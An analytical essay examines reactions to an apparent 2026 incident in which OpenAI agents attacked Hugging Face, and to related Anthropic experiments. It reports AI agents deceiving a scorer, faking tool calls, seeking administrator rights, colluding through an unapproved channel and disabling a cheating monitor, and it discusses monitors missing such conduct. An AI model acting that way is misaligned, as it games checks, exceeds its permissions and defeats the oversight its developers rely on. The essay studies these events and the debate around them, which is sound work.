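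The bad behavior spread well beyond hacking. When the model could see the program that would grade it, it complied with 29 percent of harmful requests, including ones about biological weapons, compared with 0.7 percent for the version it was trained from. In another test it had full control of its machine, and in 68 percent of runs it shut down a monitor that was looking for cheating. It nevertheless scored much like the starting version on standard alignment audits. A developer that relied on those audits might have missed the change, although Anthropic's training monitors flagged nearly all the environments where the model cheated.

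This is good evidence that faulty training tasks can make a model dangerous at a company other than OpenAI, but it doesn't show how often they will. The researchers chose bad environments on purpose and left out the alignment training and monitoring that Anthropic uses in production, so the company regards the experiment as a plausible but pessimistic picture of training without its safeguards. The regular models used for comparison had received alignment training and also had fewer chances to cheat, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. When the researchers gave the cheating model further alignment training, the measured rates of attacks and harmful answers fell to zero, though they don't claim that its interest in reward had disappeared.

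The experiment also failed to reproduce the strangest behavior seen in July. The model showed no sign of colluding to help other runs score well or of trying to preserve itself. This again suggests that the swarm had a separate cause, most likely OpenAI's training for collaboration.

Other researchers got different results. As its title indicates, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to cheat without becoming badly misaligned in other ways. So a developer can't assume that every faulty task produces a model like Anthropic's, or that a cheating model is otherwise sound.

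Both sides can use Anthropic's findings. Stokes can argue that the cause is mundane and that known methods reduce it, while Mowshowitz can argue that mistakes of a kind every developer makes were enough to produce a model that attacks its own company's systems.

### Newport's correction

In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, tried to make the agents themselves sound mundane. He described an agent as a simple program running in a loop, which adds the result of each step to its prompt, the text it sends to a language model. After many rounds the prompt becomes so long that it confuses the model, so programmers let the main loop hand single steps to secondary loops, which start with a clean prompt and report back. Newport wrote that a "swarm" was better described as a way of managing prompts.

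Many coding products work that way, but that isn't what happened at OpenAI. Readers told him so, and after looking more closely at the METR and Redwood report, he added a correction on 1 September. He wrote that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent loops, each of which delegated little or nothing, and that the model's training in cooperation might have made the messages between the loops "somewhat expected".

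Newport first wrote that OpenAI had designed the division of labor and that agents assigning work to each other were a product feature. In the corrected version, agents that OpenAI had launched separately found each other through a channel nobody had approved and divided up the work themselves. This behavior is what alarmed people, and the correction replaces Newport's original explanation of it with one close to OpenAI's own account.

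Much of the rest of his post doesn't depend on the mistake. He compared long-running agents to a game of telephone in which the program acts on every garbled message, so the result drifts from what anyone wanted. A reader objected that the July agents had clear technical goals and pursued them intelligently. Both descriptions fit part of the evidence, since the agents were methodical but spent days trying to defeat a check that OpenAI's scorer didn't make.

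Newport and Klonick both reject the talk of rogue AI but still want tighter rules for AI companies. Newport wants the companies to stop running such experiments and regulators to impose strict liability rules for the damage. For cybersecurity, he prefers a model that a human expert consults in conversation. Another reader replied that having a person approve every step doesn't scale, and that agents can do things such a tool can't. That may be true, but it is an argument about what the extra capability is worth.

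### The quarrel over Patel's words

The dispute over describing AI in human terms was already under way in July, when Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* answered critics who considered such terms a category error. Patel's essay intensified the dispute. He had compared two leading agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great, and described others as "giddy with excitement". *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) recounts that many readers were attacking the rhetoric within a day.

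The neuroscientist Anil Seth called the essay "dangerously misleading". He agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that testing and sandboxes needed to improve a great deal. But according to Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, he feared that describing the agents in human terms would distract from those failures and lead people to think that AI systems are conscious and deserve legal rights. In the same article, the economist Christian Catalini urged people to look at incentives. He wrote that the model had not wanted to escape, and that security suffers because the race between AI companies rewards anything that produces better models.

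In *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI hype, adopted Seth's phrase. He found Patel's essay well written and compelling, and saw this as part of the problem. He applied to it a remark the writer Douglas Hofstadter had made about the futurist Ray Kurzweil, that his good and crazy ideas were so thoroughly mixed that nobody could tell them apart. Mowshowitz complained that Marcus's evidence was mostly other people's complaints.

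Catalini's explanation doesn't really compete with Patel's, because commercial pressure can explain why OpenAI tested its agents in a poor sandbox but not why the agents tried to deceive a scorer once they were there. Seth's warning about consciousness is worth heeding, but describing the agents' aims doesn't have to imply that they feel anything, and Mowshowitz pointed out that none of the alarming conclusions require that they do.

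The philosopher Raphaël Millière had a more practical objection. In Mowshowitz's summary, human language gives people an excuse to dismiss the story as sensationalist. Mowshowitz gave this little weight because he thought people would attack any successful attempt to communicate. But Gizmodo presented the whole affair as a debate about AI consciousness, which the outside investigators had not set out to study. Patel's wording helped his essay reach a large audience, but it also gave readers another subject to argue about.

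Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who works on AI, objected that the human terms were imprecise. Mowshowitz answered that terms such as "coordination-collapse" and "resource-exhaustion" describe the episode badly. He has a point about those two, because coordination grew during the attack and some of the volunteers had large budgets left. When Kasirzadeh pushed back, he accepted that formal terms can be used to discuss how to govern many interacting agents, but he didn't expect anyone to get far that way.

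Haldar suggested using the dry style of an official plane crash report instead. That style would have suited the timeline well. But crash investigators also describe what the pilots believed and were trying to do, because the position of the controls often makes no sense otherwise.

Patel made a similar defense in an addendum on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. He wrote that he saw no value in avoiding the language of intention and collaboration when the behavior was "impossible to make sense of without these concepts". He added that the agents called themselves a "collective", and that he would call an alien species that behaved this way a civilization.

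Mowshowitz went further and said that describing current AI systems in human terms is the only way to predict them well. He thinks people can use such language too much or too little, but that using it too much is usually the smaller mistake. He goes slightly less far with it than Patel does. He also rejected a description of the agents as a "hive mind", which he thought fitted them no better than it fits a company or an army.

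The agents' vocabulary is weak support for any of this. Models learn to write from human text, which often describes collectives and sacrifices, so they would probably use these words whether or not they were accurate. The claim about prediction is much stronger and can be checked against a case.

### One sacrifice, described in different ways

Patel quoted an agent deciding whether to end its run early, with budget left, so that others could learn about the scorer. The agent noted that the step was irreversible and wrote "gut says don't throw away", but it decided that the information was worth more to the many others than its own chance was to it, and agreed to go ahead.

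Patel describes this as a soldier in a surrounded platoon running into the open so that the rest can see where the guns are. A reader who accepts this picture will expect the agent to stay loyal even when loyalty harms it, to fear its end, and perhaps to help its comrades again in a later battle.

In mechanical terms, a program sent a long text to a language model trained toward persistence and cooperation. The text contained a task, a record of failed attempts and requests from other programs. The model returned text that discussed costs and benefits and committed to submitting early. A reader of this description will correctly expect that the behavior depends on the text, and that there would have been no sacrifice without the requests. But the description would fit just as well if the model had refused. It also doesn't indicate that hundreds of other agents would work on the same few projects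 for days.

A third description is that the agent believed a scorer would check its methods, thought it was unlikely to pass, and gave some weight to helping others. This leads to more definite predictions: agents with poor prospects should volunteer most readily, agents that still hope to pass should hesitate or back out, and agents should stop volunteering if they learn that the scorer accepts any correct flag.

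The July volunteers match the first two expectations fairly well, since many thought they had little left to lose and at least one backed out to protect its own run. They match the soldier's loyalty less well, although a few agents went ahead when they seemed to have something to lose. Nobody has tested the expectation about the scorer. One of Newport's readers used this example to defend the intentional stance, the philosophers' term for predicting a system's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and goals.

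So Patel and Mowshowitz are right that some human language is useful. The words that help us predict what agents will do are plain ones such as "believed" and "tried". "Sacrifice" is acceptable if it means only that an agent gave up a chance of passing. "Civilization" adds little except the expectation of a lasting tradition, and three short-lived groups are weak evidence of that.

### Can anyone trust an agent's account of itself?

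Newport had a deeper objection, which applies to the plain words too. Most of what people know about the agents' beliefs comes from their chains of thought, but he cited studies in which models produced plausible reasoning that had little to do with how they reached their answers. He also cited research suggesting that a model reminded that it is an AI tends to write like the AIs in science fiction. He thought using selected quotations to suggest a unified, malicious entity bordered on research malpractice.

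The outside investigators didn't claim to have found such an entity, and their evidence included the agents' actions as well as their words. Agents wrote that they would fake a tool call and then faked one. If a program carries out a plan, it matters little whether the plan came from a novel.

The writer Venkatesh Rao suggested a middle position, using the example of a robot in an Isaac Asimov story that does its job well because it believes it serves a "Master". According to Rao, the belief may be necessary to what the robot does and still be a false explanation of why it works. Similarly, talk of a collective could have influenced what the July agents did next, since each agent read its own earlier words and those of others, even if that talk did not accurately describe what happened inside the model.

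Anthropic's Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly during its attack that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic accepted that the model believed this. Anthropic later tested the claim by rerunning the model from points in the transcript with different evidence about whether the environment was real. Clearer evidence that it was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

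Newport is therefore right that a chain of thought can mislead both people and machines. Anthropic found that its new transcript monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because they relied on the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. But doubting that reasoning didn't make the incident more innocent, because the reasoning was the best excuse for what the model did.

Opus 4.7 gave a different result. It had assumed that its target was a permitted part of the exercise, and it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Its stated assumption therefore seemed to affect its behavior. OpenAI could run a similar test on IM1 by telling some agents that the scorer checks only the flag. If those agents stopped trying to alter their records, the beliefs that agents wrote about in July were probably guiding them.

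## Richard Hanania and the spread of AI doomerism beyond safety circles

Richard Hanania, an American political writer with his own newsletter, objected more bluntly than Newport. In early September he asked on social media why the incidents people worried about always amounted to agents posting on a message board, and never to a death or a billion-dollar theft. He allowed that the systems might not be advanced enough yet, but asked, "at what point do we say doomer predictions haven't come true?"

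The hack had not converted Hanania. But other people outside AI safety were starting to say in public that AI might kill everyone, and within days the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were both calling for slower development. The hack can explain only part of this, because on 8 September an Anthropic researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning that spread very widely.

### Hanania's arithmetic

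Before the hack, Hanania had already argued in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction* that doom requires every argument against it to fail, so skeptics need only one of their arguments to be right. If there are ten such arguments, each with a 20 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent.

He then listed eight arguments and made up a probability for each. For example, he gave a 35 percent chance that AI research will stall and a 10 percent chance that a superintelligent AI will be benevolent. By multiplying the chances that each argument is wrong, he got a 12 percent chance that the doomers are right. He also gave a 40 percent chance that nobody could prevent the catastrophe and a 40 percent chance that politics would block a solution. That left 0.12 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about a 4 percent chance of a disaster that people could avert.

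The multiplication is correct only if the eight arguments are independent, and Hanania himself noticed that two pairs overlap. Counting each pair as one argument, with the higher of its two figures, raises the 12 percent to 22 and the 4 percent to 8. A reader objected that the same method could prove the opposite, because anyone who lists enough ways for AI to kill everyone and gives each a modest probability can make survival look unlikely.

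The method can still give a rough idea of how much the hack should have changed the estimate of someone with his views. The hack bears on two of the eight arguments: that alignment will be easy because people can tell a model to use common sense, and that a model will seek power only if someone programs it to. The July agents ignored an instruction to use the intended method and tried to get administrator rights, which nobody had told them to do. Halving Hanania's figures for both arguments raises his estimate from 12 to 17 percent, which a skeptic could still accept.

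Hanania thinks even a 4 percent risk is high enough that some people should work on the problem, but he worries more about the harm of scaring everyone else. He expects AI to be a huge benefit if it doesn't destroy humanity, and fears that frightened politicians and business leaders could delay it indefinitely, as happened with nuclear power. He applauded doomers as long as they looked for technical fixes and didn't lobby for government control. Much of what he had warned against happened in September.

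Hanania's question about predictions deserves an answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI will kill everyone, replied that people had been asking a year earlier why AI systems never broke out of sandboxes, and a year before that why they couldn't write whole applications. That is a fair complaint about critics who keep raising their standard of evidence, but Yudkowsky didn't name a result that would count against his own view. The absence of deaths so far is weak evidence against it, since few people on either side expected AI agents to be killing anyone by 2026. Another user listed what doomers expect next, including lasting rogue deployments inside AI companies and collusion between the AI monitors meant to catch misbehavior. A list like that would give Hanania the test he asked for if it included dates.

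### What happened before Coxon

A short chronology helps to separate the effects of the hack from those of the resignation.

- 24 March: The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes a public that has lost interest in the subject.
- 21 July: OpenAI admits that its agents attacked Hugging Face.
- End of July: More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies sign the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, the appeal to the US government that Alexander welcomed.
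- 10 August: Representative Greg Casar and dozens of other members of Congress demand more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their security lapses.
- 26 August: OpenAI, and METR with Redwood Research, publish their reports.
- 8 September: Coxon announces his resignation. In the same week, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders put forward a bill to ban superintelligence.
- 12 September: NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) covers the appeals by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, and OpenAI's decision to delay selling shares to the public.
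- 14 September: Two more researchers from leading AI companies warn that AI could wipe out humanity.

A few years before 2026, more than 30,000 people signed a letter demanding a pause in AI development, and prominent scientists toured the world to warn of extinction. The subject faded once people began using AI for work, school and children's parties, though nobody had shown that the danger was unreal. Some of the alarm in 2026 was therefore probably old alarm returning, and its earlier disappearance shows that public attention can shift without much new evidence.

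The first reactions to the hack were limited. In late July, Platformer complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge its implications. The writer disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* quoted a reporter's notes from Altman's visit to Congress around the same time. Altman answered "not really" when asked whether Hugging Face had come up in his meetings. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but his answer fits the other signs that the hack had not yet become a major political subject.

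Altman also called the employees' letter "very important" and said OpenAI had helped word it. That makes the letter a little less impressive as a protest, because employees risk less by signing something management helped write. It is still good evidence that many people inside the companies were concerned a month before outsiders learned the size of the message board, and well before anyone had heard of Coxon.

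The August reports reached further, and the METR and Redwood investigation was the top story on the New York Times home page for several hours. Tom Whipple of The Times in London wrote of the doomers that "the bonkerness of reality has caught up with the bonkerness of their predictions". But around 1 September, in *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, Mowshowitz wrote that readers of blogs like his now took the matter seriously, and he was still asking how to make the rest of the world do the same. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers in AI safety, argued in *'Warning shots' for AI* that the hack had received less attention than it deserved. Both wanted more attention and might have complained in any case, but they followed the coverage closely, and neither thought that the fear had spread far by then.

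Casar was among the most persistent members of Congress. He told OpenAI that its answers were insufficient, that it had not released the logs he had requested, and that the investigation's limited scope deeply concerned him. His bill with Sanders goes much further. According to its summary, it would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Mowshowitz welcomed the bill's seriousness but thought it defined superintelligence so broadly that models already on sale would arguably qualify.

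A bill by two critics of the tech industry doesn't show that their voters share the fear. The financial journalist Joe Weisenthal observed that Sanders could easily have campaigned against data centers instead, and that concern about AI development itself was "not yet in the popular zeitgeist". The administration hadn't been persuaded either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause, because nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

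### Speaking up without changing one's mind

Mowshowitz described a "preference cascade" in which people finally admitted that they thought AI might well kill everyone. He wrote that it had begun before Coxon resigned and that Coxon turned it into an avalanche. The idea draws on economist Timur Kuran's work on revolutions that take everyone by surprise. People hide an unpopular opinion because they expect to suffer for voicing it. Each person who speaks makes it safer for the next, so an opinion can go from almost invisible to commonplace within days.

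Suppose ten worried researchers will each speak out once a certain number of colleagues have. The first needs none, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on, so all ten end up speaking. If the second needed two instead, only the first would speak, and the public would hear a lone eccentric, even though all ten were just as worried as before.

A small event can therefore set off a large outcry without changing many beliefs. The hack may have persuaded people that the danger was real, or it may only have made them less embarrassed to admit a fear they already had. Whipple's remark suggests how it could have reduced that embarrassment, since talk of AI takeover sounded less odd after people had read about hundreds of agents breaking into a company.

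The policy writer Dean Ball, who published a mea culpa on AI safety around the start of September, may be an example. As Mowshowitz understood it, Ball had held some of his worries for a while but played them down, partly because he still didn't expect superintelligence and was writing for people who took the subject less seriously than he did. If that is right, the hack may not have changed Ball's opinions much, even though his readers learned something new about them.

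Mowshowitz's evidence comes mostly from the people he reads, who work on AI or write about it constantly. When he wrote that everyone was finally saying it out loud, he was describing this small and unusually vocal group, and even there opinion was divided. The journalist Charlie Warzel watched the clip of Cotra discussing AI takeover on Patel's podcast and said all he could feel was the chasm between people who took it seriously and people who heard fantasy or marketing.

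### Why this resignation spread

Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He accused both companies of caring more about beating each other than about acting responsibly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his post had more than 115 million views by the next day. That figure doesn't show how many people read the post or were persuaded by it, but news organizations from TIME and NBC to Variety covered him. He told Bret Baier of Fox News that self-improving AI systems could be capable of taking over the world by the end of the decade if development didn't slow down.

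Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that people had been giving similar warnings for years. Andrew Doyle, a British satirist, listed some of them. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safety team at Anthropic, quit in February 2026 and said the world was in peril. Neither warning reached nearly as many people as Coxon's.

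The hack is a natural explanation for the difference. In February, a reader who wanted an example of AI agents escaping people's control could only cite laboratory tests. By September there was a real attack, with two long reports about it and a podcast full of quotations. Coxon's warning that superhuman systems could soon "hack anything" would have sounded much more speculative before July.

But much else had changed between February and September. In the weeks around the resignation, a model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, and its chief scientist warned that alignment was not keeping up. Coxon also had a striking personal story. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. With so many differences, comparing the resignations can't show how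 much of the attention came from the hack.

People's own explanations offer a little evidence. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* attributes its writer's change of mind to the hack. It was posted on a forum for effective altruism, the charitable movement that has funded much AI safety work. The writer had put the chance of doom at 5 to 15 percent, mostly on instinct, and had scoffed at the idea that an AI would try to escape during an evaluation. After the hack, the writer came to see serious loss of control as the default outcome unless society responds. But the writer already worked for an organization focused on AI safety, so the post shows fear growing within safety circles rather than spreading beyond them. *Alone again facing the possibility of AI takeover*, on the same forum, is by someone who was apparently worried before the report and found it worse than expected.

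Borretti, a blogger, was further from the field. *The Education of a Doomer* (2026), published on the day of Coxon's resignation, explains how he went from being generally optimistic about AI to being "extremely concerned". He groups his reasons under economics, alignment, control and stagnation, and under control he includes people deferring to AI in their writing and programming. A single security incident could hardly account for all of these reasons. That week, OpenAI endorsed California bills it had earlier declined to support, and its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, cited another reason for the change, the recent jump in what AI models could do.

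The word "doomerism" also covers different opinions. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit that month, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, said only that advanced AI could pose an existential risk, and called for guarantees about its safety. Neither man is close to certain of doom, but headline writers tended to group such people together.

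After Coxon, more insiders came forward. Wright's *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns* (2026) describes one of them, Bilal Chughtai, who had just left Google DeepMind and thought AI could "kill us all". He had worked on safety there, so his belief is weak evidence of opinion elsewhere in the company. But his decision to announce it within a week of Coxon fits the idea of a cascade.

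None of this measures what ordinary people thought. A poll could measure it by asking the same question before July, between the August reports and Coxon's resignation, and later in the autumn. A single poll in October would not separate the effects of the hack, the resignation and the new models, and it would also pick up worries about jobs or data centers that have nothing to do with extinction.

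### The backlash

The reaction against the alarm came from the left and the right. On 14 September, two left-wing American publications ran opposing articles. In The Nation, Futrelle (2026) told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. In The Intercept, Lennard (2026) objected in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption distracts from data centers and AI weapons while technology executives get rich.

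Doyle wrote for readers more likely to be tired of climate activists than of executives. He warned them that they would instinctively dismiss the fear of AI as more doom-mongering, and that this was too easy. Among conservatives, The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* attacked the coverage of Coxon, whom it portrayed as promoting government regulation. These divisions are some evidence that the subject had spread beyond its usual circles, because magazines with no particular interest in AI safety felt they had to take a position.

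Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that when insiders warn that their product could end humanity, they are also presenting it as supremely important and worth unprecedented investment. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, likewise described the fear as a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else.

Some executives may well think this way, and a claim can be both sincere and good for business. But the argument fits the events of that summer badly. OpenAI learned only after Hugging Face went public that its agents had carried out the attack, and it kept quiet about the agents' posts on a German wiki until outsiders found them. A company that wanted to advertise its dangerous agents would have been glad to disclose both. Coxon gave up his equity, and OpenAI put off its share sale in the month when the supposed advertising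 was most effective. The sales theory is more convincing when applied to the companies' earlier and vaguer talk of extinction, which required no sacrifice from them.

Pinker made a similar complaint to Lennard's, writing that talk of doom changes the subject from immediate threats such as bioterrorism and cybersecurity breaches. The writer Andy Masley answered that only a few years ago, people had treated these same threats as ridiculous doomer fantasies that distracted from real problems. The researcher Gavin Leech replied that the distraction doesn't happen, and that hearing about extinction raises people's concern about immediate harms slightly more than hearing about those harms does. The hack is hard to fit into either category. It was an immediate harm to Hugging Face, and the independent audits and incident reports that would help prevent another one are useful whether or not one worries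 about AI takeover.

*‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) instead compares alarm about AI to the reaction to the pandemic. But Covid was a real danger, and much of the argument was about which measures did more good than harm. The Democratic pollster David Shor drew the opposite lesson from the pandemic. He recalled that in 2017 he and his colleagues kept reprimanding an effective altruist on their team for slipping material about pandemics into their polling work. Then a pandemic came, followed by the rapid AI progress that effective altruists had also predicted, and Shor now gives more weight to their warnings.

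Other critics doubted the experts themselves. Around the time of Coxon's resignation, several Anthropic employees wrote that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within years. Newport answered in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build a superintelligence. In a New York Times opinion piece, he also traced the fear to Yudkowsky and the rationalists, an online movement he portrayed as melodramatic and strange. Mowshowitz complained that Newport never asked whether the arguments were true. Mowshowitz is right that an idea's origin can't refute it, but it can show that many apparently separate believers got the idea from the same place, which matters when counting them.

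Stratechery's *Hugging Face* page describes Amodei's proposal to pace AI development as unrealistic and mostly geared to political control of AI. Even someone who shares Amodei's fear could agree that the proposal is unrealistic, because getting rivals to slow down together is much harder than agreeing on a danger.

### When a changed mind is evidence

A belief can spread because it is true, but also because it is frightening, fashionable or newly safe to express. A post's popularity is therefore weak evidence that its claims are true, because a well-written warning from an insider could spread just as fast if the insider were mistaken.

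The number of people who believe the danger is serious matters less than whether they reached that view independently. Suppose each researcher is twice as likely to raise the alarm if the danger is serious as if it isn't. Ten researchers who raise it independently should multiply the odds that the danger is serious by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, but if nine of them are simply following the first, all ten together should only double the odds. The researchers who spoke out in September were somewhere in between. They had firsthand experience of the models, but many had read the same authors and knew what their colleagues thought.

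Accounts of becoming a doomer are also a biased sample, because people who read the same reports without alarm rarely write long posts about them. These accounts therefore don't show that most readers reacted the same way.

Coxon's sacrifice makes it much more likely that he meant what he wrote, but people give up money for mistaken beliefs too. His statement would be more informative to outsiders if he had seen evidence the companies hadn't published and could describe it. Cotra's change of mind is more informative because she read transcripts that few others have seen and listed exactly where her expectations had been wrong. The writer on the effective altruism forum had only the public record and admitted to a habit of bending the facts to fit a gut feeling. Other people can read the same record, so they needn't count that writer's reaction as additional evidence.

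People who change their minds without secret information can still be worth learning from if they give up a specific belief for a reason that others can check. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, wrote that he had long been reassured by the idea that AI systems would become more virtuous as they became smarter, and that the better models in a group would restrain the worse ones. The July attack is good evidence against the second idea, since the agents that objected failed to stop the others. It is less clear whether smarter models become more virtuous. Anthropic's newer models did less harm than an older one in its simulated tests, but they had also recognized that the tests were simulated.
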